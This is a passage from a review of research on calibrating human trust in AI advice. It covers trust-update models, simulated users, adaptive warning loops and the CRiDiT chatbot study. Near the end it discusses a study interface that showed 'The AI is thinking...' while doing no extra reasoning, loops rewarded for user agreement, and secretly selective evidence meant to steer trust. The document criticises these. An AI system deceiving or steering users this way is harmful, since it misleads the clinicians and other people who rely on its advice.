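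Asking people to reflect on the advice has also produced little so far. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Everyone answered alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of support. The counts for the second step show how poorly people judged the bare suggestions:

RAIR = 200 / 481 = 42%

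RSR = 109 / 203 = 54%

The two add up to about 95%, so people were no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones than if they had switched at random. In the third step, seeing the AI's confidence significantly improved accuracy, but answering questions that prompted reflection did not, and neither did stating their own confidence. With only 18 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the paper is inconsistent about whether text or visual explanations helped. But the pattern makes sense if people did not know enough to evaluate a suggestion, because thinking longer would not supply the missing information.

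Friction also takes time. A ten-second delay on each of 200 scans adds 33 minutes to a radiologist's day, and with an accurate aid, most of that time is spent on correct advice. A hospital can limit the delay to low-confidence cases, but only if it has first checked that the aid's errors are concentrated there.

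## Modelling how trust changes and testing on simulated users

Three displays, three kinds of training and two lengths of delay make 18 combinations. At 215 people per arm, the figure from the earlier calculation, a hospital would need nearly 3,900 clinicians to test them all. With a good model of how trust changes, the hospital could try all 18 on simulated users and recruit clinicians only for the few that did best. Such a model could also predict a user's next decision, which would let the software step in before a mistake. Both uses need a model that behaves like real users, and there is little evidence that current models do.

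### A simple rule for updating trust

The simplest models treat trust as a number T from 0 to 1, the user's estimate of the chance that the next recommendation will be right. After each case, the user moves T part of the way towards 1 if the AI was right, or towards 0 if it was wrong:

after right advice: new T = T + α(1 − T)

after wrong advice: new T = T − βT

The learning rates α and β determine how far T moves. Researchers often make β larger than α, because some experiments have found that people lose trust faster after an error than they gain it after a success. Hani, Margondai and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Machine*, used average rates of 0.10 and 0.30 to simulate automated driving. Suppose a user with these rates starts at 0.50 and the AI is wrong on the fourth and ninth cases:

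| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Trust afterwards | 0.550 | 0.595 | 0.636 | 0.445 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.595 | 0.636 | 0.445 | 0.501 |

The AI was right in eight of the ten cases, but the user trusts it no more than at the start. Over a longer run, trust stops drifting when the average gain from successes equals the average loss from errors. For an AI that is right with probability p, this happens at:

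T* = pα / [pα + (1 − p)β] = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.57

Trust therefore averages 57% for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 86% for one that is right 95% of the time, however long the user works with it. Average trust would match accuracy only if the two learning rates were equal, so experience alone would never calibrate someone who reacts more strongly to errors than to correct answers.

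Published data suggest that the rule is too simple. Under the rule, once two users start seeing the same cases, the difference in their trust shrinks by at least a tenth with each case. In the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, only about 7% of the effect of the five confident errors should therefore have remained 25 questions later, but people who had seen the errors were still betting about a fifth less than the others. A smaller α would make the caution last longer, but it would also lower the level at which trust settles.

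### Learning what an AI's confidence means

The simple rule also ignores the AI's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied how people adapt to that confidence. They recruited 200 people online for 50 rounds of a task. In each round, participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the truth. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in all four groups.

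| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Someone who made perfect use of the scores would have reached 97%.

The researchers' model has two quantities that change with experience. Baseline trust, b, is how far the person trusts the AI whatever its confidence, and sensitivity, w, is how much weight they give to the confidence score:

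log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

The log-odds of a probability p is log[p/(1 − p)], which is zero at 50%. After each round, the model calculates the prediction error δ, which is 1 minus the perceived accuracy if the AI was right and 0 minus the perceived accuracy if it was wrong. It then updates both quantities:

new b = b + (learning rate for b) × δ

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × δ × log-odds of stated confidence

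This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a basic form of reinforcement learning that psychologists first developed to explain conditioning. On average, people started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they treated a stated confidence of 50% as about 65% and one of 90% as about 89%. Suppose the AI then gives an answer with 90% confidence and is wrong. With the model's estimated learning rates for errors in the overconfident group (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The person now treats 50% as 55% and 90% as 82%.

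People coped well with confidence that was too high or too low, but many had trouble when it was reversed. In that group, 44% were right in at most 60% of the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the 44% is roughly 14 points. Most of the people who struggled stopped using the confidence scores, and their average sensitivity ended at about zero. Those who adapted learned to read the scores backwards and ended at −2.15.

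The results are also evidence against the idea that people lose and gain trust at a fixed ratio. In the overconfident group, baseline trust changed faster after errors than after successes (0.46 against 0.29), but in the underconfident group it changed much faster after successes (0.51 against 0.14). Li and Steyvers think that people learn most from whichever outcome is most informative about the AI. This is plausible, but they estimated the learning rates separately for each group, so the model can't predict how fast people would adapt to an AI with a different pattern of confidence.

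The model correctly predicted 75% of people's decisions, but the researchers had fitted it to those same decisions. People also had no opinion of their own about the dots to compare with the AI's answer, whereas a radiologist usually has one and may wait weeks to find out whether she or the AI was right.

### Structural equation models

To predict decisions during real work, software has to estimate trust from what users do. A structural equation model is a set of equations linking what researchers can observe, such as whether a driver takes over, to what they can't, such as trust. The dynamic version also links the values of these variables from one moment to the next.

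*Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (Kaneko and Yamada, 2024) presents a model that links the AI's performance, the person's own performance, the person's trust (defined as their estimate of the AI's performance), the decision to delegate and any warning the system had shown. The data came from an earlier experiment in which 194 people decided at 30 checkpoints whether to look for potholes themselves or leave it to a drone's AI, which became worse halfway through. The model predicted over-trust one step ahead with 90% accuracy, compared with 57% to 59% for standard methods that extrapolate from past values. Every case it flagged as over-trust was correct, but it missed 28% of over-trust cases.

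That is a weak test, because Kaneko and Yamada checked the predictions on the same data they had used to estimate the model. They also tried the method on 49 people who watched 22 clips from a supposedly self-driving car and pressed a key when they would have taken over. Accuracy was 98% in the results table and 99% in the abstract, compared with 83% to 85% for the standard methods. But they re-estimated the equations for this task, so the result does not show that a model built on drones works for cars.

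We may also learn little about trust from the 98%. The researchers counted over-trust when people failed to take over while the AI was performing worse than a human, and they had scheduled the AI's poor performance for the middle nine clips. Predicting over-trust in all of those clips and no others might also have worked well, but the paper does not make this comparison. Outside an experiment, the software could rarely detect that its own performance had just dropped.

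### Markov models with hidden trust

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) also models what the software should do next. The software assigns a probability to each level of trust the user might have, updates the probabilities when the user acts, and chooses the action with the best expected result.

Suppose the software thinks a clinician is equally likely to have high or low trust. Clinicians with high trust accept 80% of recommendations, and those with low trust accept 40%. If she accepts one, the probability that her trust is high rises to 67%:

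0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

After a clinician accepts a second recommendation from the software, the probability that she has high trust in it is 80%. If a disclaimer lowers the trust of 30% of the clinicians who have high trust, showing it to her reduces that probability to 56%. The software shows the disclaimer only if it predicts that this will improve her decisions.

Herse, Vitale and Williams (2023), in *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration*, built a model of this kind from an experiment in which 118 laypeople looked for viral pneumonia in X-rays with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Before each recommendation, the AI showed a disclaimer, asked for more information about the image, or did neither. People changed their answers in 26% of cases when it did neither, 23% with the disclaimer and 22% with the request.

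The researchers turned each participant into a simulated user and had the POMDP choose among the three options in 100 rounds of 20 cases. It inferred trust from the criterion c, which measures how far a person leans towards accepting advice. The researchers set its starting probabilities using nine-tenths of the participants and tested it on the rest, repeating this until everyone had been in the test group. The simulated users were right in 63% of cases with the POMDP, 58% when the AI never showed either addition and 55% when it chose among the options at random. Always following the AI would have given about 60%.

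Part of the gain may be an artefact. Each simulated user had a fixed sensitivity and criterion for each option and level of difficulty, so the software mainly had to find out which option suited which user. The researchers had estimated these values from only ten real cases per combination, or 20 per option. If someone's true accuracy were 58% with every option, their scores on three independent sets of 20 cases would differ by luck, and the best of the three would average about 9 percentage points too high. The simulation treats these chance differences as permanent, so the software can exploit them. Splitting the participants into groups doesn't solve this, because the values estimated for the test users also reflect luck.

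The software also learned from cases with known answers, which made up 1,000 of the 2,000 that each simulated user completed. Few hospitals could provide that many. Herse and colleagues recommend testing on people after a successful simulation, as Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues had done for an earlier POMDP that chose a robot's actions.

### Simulated drivers and simulated psychologists

Hani and colleagues simulated 24,000 drivers, giving them random starting trust, learning rates and tolerance for risk rather than copying real participants. Each driver made 1,000 decisions with an automated assistant that was right 60%, 70% or 90% of the time. The assistant gave either no explanation, its confidence, a brief reason, or full information (its confidence, a reason and its uncertainty).

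With full information, the average gap between a driver's trust and the assistant's accuracy was 0.261, compared with 0.454 without any. Drivers followed 42.9% of recommendations with full information and 17.6% without any. They made the right decision 72.1% and 69.2% of the time, respectively, compared with 71.3% for unaided drivers.

The researchers set the average learning rates at 0.30 after errors and 0.10 after successes, which made simulated trust fall three times faster after errors than it rose after successes. The abstract reports this difference as a result, and the paper treats it as confirming earlier research. But a simulation can't confirm an assumption built into it, whether it runs for a thousand decisions or 24 million. The P values don't add support either, because anyone can make them smaller by simulating more drivers.

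The main result, that transparency calibrates trust, probably has the same problem. With these learning rates, the simple rule would bring average trust to 0.33, 0.44 and 0.75 for the three accuracy levels. Drivers with full information ended at 0.58, 0.69 and 0.86, close to the assistant's true accuracy. Drivers with no information stayed between 0.43 and 0.52, near where they had started. Transparency must therefore have changed how the simulated drivers learned, but the paper does not give the rule for that change.

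Some of the numbers also conflict. On average, the assistant was right in 733 of every 1,000 cases. Drivers who accepted only 176 recommendations must have rejected more than 550 correct ones, but the paper reports 16.3 such errors per 1,000 decisions.

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulates psychologists reviewing an AI's ratings of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. It expands 276 recorded clinical interviews into 480,000 simulated decisions, 10,000 for each of 48 combinations of display, explanation, confirmation step, time limit and decision policy. The simulated psychologists can accept a rating, raise it, lower it or defer the decision. They are more likely to accept when the predicted risk is high, and each policy adds a tendency to raise, lower or defer, and some random noise.

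In the simulation, requiring an extra click to override the AI increased acceptance by 22.9 percentage points. The published algorithm models the click by turning every override whose probability is below a set threshold into an acceptance, so acceptance can only rise, by an amount that depends on the threshold. The step that chooses an action has no term for explanations or display format, so the simulation can't show whether either would affect a psychologist. The main results include how many ratings the psychologists accepted, but not how many of those were right.

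Cenacchi and colleagues conclude that the extra click adds little delay, because 95% of decisions took no more than about 139 milliseconds. No psychologist could review an interview that fast, so the figure describes the software's speed. Measuring how much the click slows people down would require a trial with people.

SimClinician is more useful for testing the software itself. A program presses the buttons that a psychologist would press on the actual dashboard, which can reveal a broken control or a missing log entry before anyone recruits participants. Cenacchi and colleagues warn against mistaking simulated gains for clinical benefits. They recommend running a small pilot with clinicians, adjusting the simulated psychologists to match what the clinicians did, and then running the simulation again.

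Simulations can also reveal consequences that are hard to foresee, such as the low level at which trust settles under the simple rule. Testers can check their analysis by simulating users with known learning rates, generating 20 decisions per user, and seeing whether the analysis recovers those rates. If it does not, it would not recover them from a real trial of the same size either.

### Language models as simulated participants

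A language model can simulate a participant without a hand-written rule for its trust. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared several models with people in Rel-A.I., an experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Fifty people had seen the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with strong, moderate or weak certainty, and had chosen whether to rely on the full answer or look the question up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, including college mathematics and law. The table shows the share of answers relied on, averaged across all five.

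| Participant | Strong certainty | Moderate certainty | Weak certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 93% | 93% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A designer who used Phi would conclude that people rely on an answer even when the AI sounds unsure, while one who used the smallest Qwen model would conclude that nobody relies on AI.

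Wang and Hu also tested larger models by measuring the probability each assigned to the two choices. The closest match, Mistral Small, differed from people by an average of 22.5 points. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters ranked the 15 combinations of subject and wording much as people did (a correlation of 0.87), but its rates were off by an average of 30.9 points. Most of that ranking reflects people's greater reliance on confident wording, which a designer would have guessed.

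The differences between subjects were harder to estimate. Mistral Small's estimates of them were off by 8.3 points on average, while assuming no difference between subjects would have been off by only 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that two groups of 50 people would differ from each other by about 3.5 points. That gap between groups is a useful standard for any simulated user, because a model shouldn't be expected to match people more closely than another group of people would.

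The comparison covers one task and only openly available models with up to 72 billion parameters, so larger models may do better. Zhou and colleagues' published data also don't include individual choices, and Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which wording went with which question. But Wang and Hu cite similar problems in other simulations. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users can give wrong estimates of how often people succeed at a task, and a 2026 audit of simulated surveys by Chen and colleagues found exaggerated differences between groups of people.

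Language models may still be useful for generating hypotheses. Mistral Small relied on an AI's confidently worded answers 13.3 points more often when the AI's stated specialty matched the subject of the question. The human data can't show whether people do the same, but a small trial could. Testers should prefer unpublished experiments for checks of this kind, because a published experiment's result may be in the language model's training data, and the model may repeat it.

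### Checking simulated users against people

The first check is to fit the model to some people's decisions and predict other people's. Testers should put all of a person's decisions in either the fitting data or the test data, because a model fitted to half of someone's answers may predict the rest only because it has learned that the person is stubborn. The data should also cover a realistic period. Li and Steyvers' participants finished in about nine minutes, whereas *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* used trust ratings that 53 people gave over several weeks, with delayed feedback.

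A model's score can only be judged against that of a simple rule. In the example of 1,000 decisions, always predicting that the final answer will match the AI's would be right 86.2% of the time, without using any information about trust. The same rule would be right in only 59.4% of the 340 disagreement cases, so models should be tested on those.

Designers mainly want to know how a change will affect people's behaviour, and a model can fail to predict this even if it predicts existing behaviour well. To test its model, a hospital could fit it to clinicians who use the current display, publish the RAIR and RSR it predicts for a new display, and then run the trial. The predicted change has to be large enough for the trial to detect. If the model predicts that RSR will rise from 60% to 65%, and the trial finds 63% with a margin of 5 points, the result is consistent with both the prediction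 and no change.

If the hospital has simulated all 18 combinations, it should test the best two on people, along with one that ranked near the bottom. If the low-ranked one does just as well, the simulated ranking doesn't predict how the combinations perform with people. The hospital couldn't learn this by testing only the top two.

Testers should also report which people and cases the model predicts badly, since averages can hide them. In Li and Steyvers' reversed-confidence group, average sensitivity ended at −1.2, but a little over half of the group had adapted far more than that and the rest hardly at all. A simulated user with the average value would have partly learned to read the scores backwards, and a designer might wrongly conclude that people adapt to reversed confidence given enough time. A trial should recruit enough people like those who hardly adapted, because the simulation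 represents them least well.

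## Adjusting trust while the system is in use

The displays and training described so far treat every user alike. A radiologist who already doubts the software gets the same warning as a colleague who accepts whatever it suggests. Closed-loop calibration instead estimates a user's trust during use and changes what the system shows or does when that trust doesn't match the AI's trustworthiness. It could also save users effort, since continually monitoring reliability information can add to their workload, according to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*.

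The loop has four steps:

1. Estimate how trustworthy the AI is on the current task.
2. Estimate how much the user trusts it.
3. Compare the two estimates.
4. Act if the gap passes a threshold, then repeat for the next case.

### What can go wrong at each step

To estimate trustworthiness, the system can use the AI's stated confidence, its record on similar cases, or conditions known to affect it, such as fog in front of a camera. The typical error is to use the AI's overall accuracy for a specific task. The aid in the earlier scan example is right 80% of the time overall but 60% on dense tissue. If the system used the overall figure, a radiologist who rightly trusted the aid at 60% on a dense scan would seem to trust it 20 points too little, and the system would encourage her to follow the aid.

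The system can estimate trust by asking users or by inferring it from their behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people to rate their trust from 0 to 10 after each of 30 cases. The ratings helped predict the next decision. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

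Few doctors would tolerate being asked to rate their trust after every case, but when the researchers tried to estimate these ratings from the interactions alone, they couldn't accurately predict when trust was low or high. The typical error in such estimates is to treat acceptance of the aid's advice as trust.

*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) describes a system that predicts the chance that a person will hand a task to the AI and compares it with the AI's chance of success. This comparison can go wrong even if both estimates are accurate. In one case, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The system predicted a 34.9% chance that the participant would use the AI if its confidence score was hidden, and a 65.7% chance if it was shown. Showing the score would cut the gap from 50.5 to 19.7 percentage points, so the system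 showed it.

That was a sensible decision, but matching the percentage of tasks handed over to the AI's success rate is the wrong goal. If a person is right 84% of the time and the AI 60%, the person should never use the AI, yet under this method handing over 60% of the tasks would count as perfect. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that the method ignores the person's own ability.

Finally, the system can show a warning, the AI's confidence or an explanation, or make the user wait. These actions typically go wrong by making people accept more or less advice regardless of whether it is right. Srinivasan and Thomason showed users arguments for the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons to doubt it when trust was above 8. These thresholds don't depend on the AI's accuracy. Their AI was right at most 71% of the time, so a trust level of 9 was probably too high, but users with that level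 of trust in an AI that was right 95% of the time would also have been shown reasons to doubt it.

### A warning for people who keep choosing the weaker partner

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, found a way to avoid measuring trust directly. They assume that someone who hands a task to an AI expects it to do better than they would themselves. The person therefore over-trusts the AI if both of these conditions hold:

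AI's chance of success, as the person sees it > person's own chance of success, as the person sees it

person's actual chance of success > AI's actual chance of success

The person's choice reveals the first condition, so the system has to estimate only the second. To avoid reacting to a single choice, the system shows a cue only if the person chooses the weaker AI in the current task and chose it in at least one of the previous two. Under-trust reverses both conditions, but the experiment did not test under-trust.

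Participants flew a simulated drone along a road with 30 checkpoints, and had 8.5 minutes to inspect 22 of them for potholes. At each checkpoint they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photo themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints and cut this to 50%. An indicator on the screen showed the drop, and participants had read in the instructions that people were right 75% of the time on average. Four groups received different cues, and a fifth received none.

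| Cue | Manual inspections before the storm | Manual inspections during the storm | Accuracy during the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone with eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People who received no cue barely changed their behaviour, even though thunder, poor visibility and the indicator all signalled the problem. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", worked best. Only the group that saw it made significantly more manual inspections during the storm than the group without cues. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked better because it referred to the choice the person had just made, while the other cues only signalled caution.

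The five groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (P = 0.18), but the groups were small. People who inspected the photos during the storm were right about 88% of the time, so raising the share of manual inspections from 22% to 63% should improve accuracy by about 16 points. The observed gain of 12 points is therefore plausible. The group with the message was significantly better at telling potholes from undamaged road, with a d′ of 0.92 compared with 0.38, but this d′ does not measure how well people told good advice from bad.

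A bigger concern is that the analysis covers only 116 of the 194 participants, because the other 78 flew the drone off course and ran out of time. It includes 29 people who had the written message but only 18 who had the triangle. If the groups started out the same size, about three-quarters of the message group finished but fewer than half of the triangle group did, so the people who remained in each may no longer be comparable.

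The rule can also mistake a sensible choice for over-trust. Automatic inspection took about 10 seconds and manual inspection 15, so someone short of time might reasonably choose automatic inspection even when it is less accurate. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying the person's chance of success by a factor that reflects how willing they are to do the task themselves. With a factor of 0.6, a person who is right 75% of the time is treated as being right 45% of the time, so choosing an AI that is right 50% of the time no longer counts as over-trust. Testers would have to estimate this factor for each job.

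The rule applies only after a repeated choice, so it can't prevent the first mistake. Kaneko and Yamada therefore tried to predict over-trust one step ahead, using data from the same experiment.

### A bandit that learns which answer to follow

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns which answer is likely to be best and marks each opinion that matches it as one to trust. The algorithm does not estimate the user's trust.

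The name "contextual bandit" comes from a gambler who chooses between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. A contextual bandit algorithm also has information before each choice, which here includes the features of the case, the AI's answer and the person's decision. The choices are the possible answers. After each case, the algorithm receives a reward that depends on the outcome and updates its estimates.

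One version, LinUCB, gives each possible answer a score:

score = θᵀx + √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The list x describes the context. The weights θ turn it into an expected reward, and A summarises the contexts in which the algorithm has chosen this answer before. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks with experience. Suppose "cancerous" has an expected reward of 0.70 and a bonus of 0.05, while "benign" has 0.60 and 0.20. The algorithm chooses "benign" because its total is 0.80, compared with 0.75 for "cancerous".

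The algorithm sometimes picks the answer that looks worse to learn more about it. That is reasonable for choosing advertisements but hard to defend when diagnosing a patient. It is also unnecessary if the correct diagnosis later becomes known, because both answers can then be scored against it.

Henrique and Santos measure miscalibration as the highest possible total reward minus the reward people earned. When each correct answer earns one point, this equals the number of wrong answers. People who made the best possible use of imperfect advice would still seem miscalibrated, so the measure has the same fault as outcome-graded reliance.

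The researchers replayed data from three earlier experiments, in which people had predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, estimated the risk that released defendants would break their terms, and diagnosed lesions in colonoscopy videos. No live user saw the algorithm's recommendations. In the colonoscopy data, a correct diagnosis earned one point and a wrong one lost a point. Converting the totals to accuracy gives:

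| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Endoscopists alone | 80% |
| Endoscopists with AI | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |
| Bandit using a neural network | 96% |
| Bandit using LinUCB | 90% |
| Bandit using a decision tree | 75% |

The 96% may be partly due to repetition, since the 8,619 diagnoses came from only 504 videos and each lesion appeared about 17 times. The context included the AI's confidence, which may have helped the network recognise lesions whose diagnosis it had already learned. A fairer test would train the bandit on some lesions and test it on others. The context also included the endoscopist's final decision, so in live use the advice would come after she had decided.

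A different algorithm did best on each of the three datasets, and using the wrong one could be worse than using none, as it was with the decision tree here. The researchers recommend comparing algorithms on earlier or simulated data before using one.

The decision tree did best on the defendants, but apparently by ignoring the differences between them instead of calibrating trust. The reward was 100 minus the distance between the estimated risk and the outcome, which was either 0% or 100%, so it favoured extreme estimates. If a defendant has a 30% chance of breaking the terms, an estimate of 30% earns 58 points on average, whereas an estimate of 0% earns 70. The tree earned exactly the same total in all 100 random orderings of the cases, and each total was a multiple of 100. This is what it would have earned if it gave every defendant the same extreme estimate, such as 0%.

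The abstract reports rewards that are 10% to 38% higher. These gains are worth investigating, but they don't show that people would make better decisions with the algorithm's help, since people may be no better at judging when to follow the algorithm than when to follow the AI. The method also assumes immediate and accurate feedback on each outcome, which a radiologist rarely gets.

### CRiDiT and the gap between two scores

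Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that carries out all four steps. Fifteen people used it, five each for hiring, financial and legal tasks, and the software logged 144 steps. The researchers wanted to find faults in the design, not to prove that it improves trust.

The machine-side score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects an observer's judgement, not a measurement of the chatbot's answers. Before the chatbot answers, the observer may record an event, such as a flaw, and how serious it is. Software combines these events using Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of weighing conflicting evidence, and divides belief among "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". The score is the belief in "trustworthy" plus half the belief in "undecided".

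The human-side score, also from 0 to 1, combines people's decisions to accept or reject answers (with a weight of 0.845) and their ratings (0.155). The part based on decisions is:

(answers accepted + 2a) / (answers accepted + answers rejected + 2)

Here a is a starting assumption about trust. If a is 0.5, someone who has accepted six answers and rejected two scores 0.70. Because this part measures how often people accept answers, a user who correctly accepts good answers also seems more trusting. It also changes more slowly as the number of answers grows. After 20 acceptances, one rejection lowers it only from 0.95 to 0.91.

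The gap is the human score minus the machine score. A gap above the threshold counts as over-trust, and one below minus the threshold as under-trust. The thresholds were 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring, because the researchers wanted the system to react sooner where the risk was higher. The paper traces one legal session, by a participant without legal expertise:

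| Step | Event | Human score | Machine score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The session starts | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | The observer introduces a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| 4 | The participant's trust rises | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | The observer introduces a second flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | The participant's trust falls | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
| 8 | The observer has the chatbot correct its answer | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |
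| 9 | The participant notices an inconsistency, and the observer adds an explanation | 0.650 | 0.730 | −0.080 |
| 10 | The participant's trust recovers | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 |

At step 3, the gap shrank because the chatbot got worse, which made calibration appear to improve. The paper reports that the system took no action, although the gap of −0.072 was outside the threshold of 0.06. The largest gap of the session appeared at step 5, before the participant had seen the flawed answer, so it doesn't show that the participant trusted that answer too much. It appeared because the software lowers the machine score as soon as the observer enters a flaw, but updates the human score only after the participant has rated the answer.

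### Why every CRiDiT session began in under-trust

The starting machine score of 0.925 was the language model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that developers use to compare models. Each participant's starting human score came from a questionnaire with seven-point ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These scores ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, so all 15 participants seemed to trust the chatbot too little before it had answered anything.

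A participant would have needed an average rating of at least about 6.2 out of 7 to count as well calibrated at the start of a legal task. There is no reason to expect a moderately positive questionnaire answer to equal an exam score, and a high exam score is little indication that the chatbot can weigh the evidence in an employment dispute. The system's standard message for under-trust is that it performs well in general and that people can rely on it, so the design meant encouraging everyone before the task had provided any evidence.

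Ding and colleagues propose either starting with evidence from similar tasks or leaving the calibration status undefined until there is enough evidence. Leaving it undefined seems safer for a new product, because a wrong starting score can lead the system to give people bad advice before they have any experience of their own.

The thresholds were also too small for these scores. The median absolute gap was 0.148, and 103 of the 144 steps (71.5%) were outside the thresholds. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold but the fewest steps outside it (64%), because their gaps happened to be smaller. A threshold of about 0.15 would have flagged only about half of all steps, but choosing it for that reason would not make the alarms more accurate. Testers should set thresholds by checking which gaps precede bad decisions.

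### What happened after flaws, warnings and corrections

The human score did not change after 16 of 25 degradations (recorded drops in the chatbot's quality). Under the published formula, almost any new acceptance or rejection should move the score slightly, so a change of exactly zero may mean that the participant asked a follow-up question instead of deciding, or that the software recorded no decision. The unchanged scores therefore may not show that people failed to notice the flaws or did not mind them.

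When the system showed only a warning, the human score stayed unchanged on 21 of 26 over-trust steps (81%). When trust seemed well calibrated, the system showed no warning, and the score stayed unchanged on 19 of 29 comparable steps (66%). The researchers did not assign warnings at random, so this comparison can't show that warnings make people less likely to change their minds, but it gives no sign that they help.

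Corrections narrowed the gap in all six over-trust cases, partly because the observer counts a correction as positive evidence, which raises the machine score. In three cases the human score also rose, so the gap narrowed even though the participant had become more trusting. Greater trust may have been appropriate if the chatbot really did correct its answer, but the study did not independently measure whether the answers had improved.

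Explanations that only added information narrowed the gap in one of four over-trust cases. They usually raised the human score and could not raise the machine score. Ding and colleagues conclude that the next version should use corrections for over-trust, although they acknowledge that they have not shown causation. A correction also requires the system to identify what is wrong with its answer, and a system that can do so should correct the answer regardless of how much the user trusts it.

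### False alarms and cues that people ignore

Suppose a loop warns the clinicians in the 1,000-decision example whenever it classifies a switch to the AI's answer as a likely mistake. It flags 36 of their 48 switches to wrong answers, but also 31 of their 154 switches to right ones. If the clinicians return to their first answer after every warning, they make only about five more correct decisions.

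The same loop would do harm with a better AI. If the AI were wrong in only 2% of cases and the clinicians behaved as before, they would make about 189 switches to right answers and 5 to wrong ones. The loop would give about 38 false warnings for every 4 justified ones, and obeying them all would result in 34 fewer correct decisions per 1,000. Developers therefore need to recheck a loop whenever the AI improves, even if the loop hasn't changed.

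People who receive mostly false warnings have good reason to ignore them, but they may then ignore justified ones too. In the drone experiment, the share of people whose choices triggered the written message fell from 45% at the tenth checkpoint to 7% at the fifteenth. The share who triggered the cartoon drone rose from 47% to 63% over the same period, so many people were seeing the cue and continuing as before. The written message succeeded over only a few minutes, and a radiologist might stop reading it after a month.

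Kaneko and Yamada ask what an AI should do when someone doesn't respond to a cue, and leave the question open. It would be better to log the ignored cue and later check who was right than to repeat it until the person gives in, because the person may know something the system doesn't. If people were usually right to ignore the cue, the developers should change the loop.

### Loops that reward agreement

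Outcomes are often known late, so developers may be tempted to reward a loop for something they can observe at once, such as whether the user accepted the advice. In the example of 1,000 decisions, such a loop would get the highest reward by leading the clinicians to accept all of the AI's advice. Their accuracy would fall only from 80.6% to 80%, which a hospital might not notice, but all 200 of the AI's errors would end up in final decisions, compared with 128 before.

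Minimising a gap between two scores carries a similar risk. A loop can close the gap by raising the user's trust or its own estimate of the AI, without improving any decisions. Developers should therefore keep the measure of success separate from the scores the loop uses and base it on cases with known answers.

### Steering people without their knowledge

The participants in the CRiDiT study did not know that an observer was adding instructions to their prompts, some of which were meant to introduce flaws. Deception of this kind is common in research, and researchers can remedy it by debriefing participants afterwards. If a product secretly adjusted its behaviour to its users' trust, there would be no end of study at which to debrief them.

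Srinivasan and Thomason tested a more direct deception. When trust was low, the system displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, although it did no extra reasoning. The message did not noticeably improve decisions, but a hospital should not use it even if it did, because it gives doctors a false reason to trust the advice. Doctors who found out the message was false would also have reason to doubt everything else on the screen.

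Showing true information selectively is harder to judge. The system might show a doctor with low trust three reasons why the AI's diagnosis is right, and show a colleague with high trust two reasons why the same diagnosis might be wrong. Each would probably take the display as a summary of the evidence, when the system had chosen it to raise or lower their trust. If a patient came to harm, it would matter which version the doctor had seen.

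Fixed displays also influence people and leave things out, but a hospital can inspect them, and users can learn what they omit. An adaptive system can come close to this if it tells users that it responds to their trust, lets them see both sets of reasons, and keeps a record of what it showed. Testers should check whether the benefit remains when users are told about the adaptation. If the adaptation works only on people who don't know about it, it probably isn't helping them judge the advice.

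### The control condition that would show the loop helps

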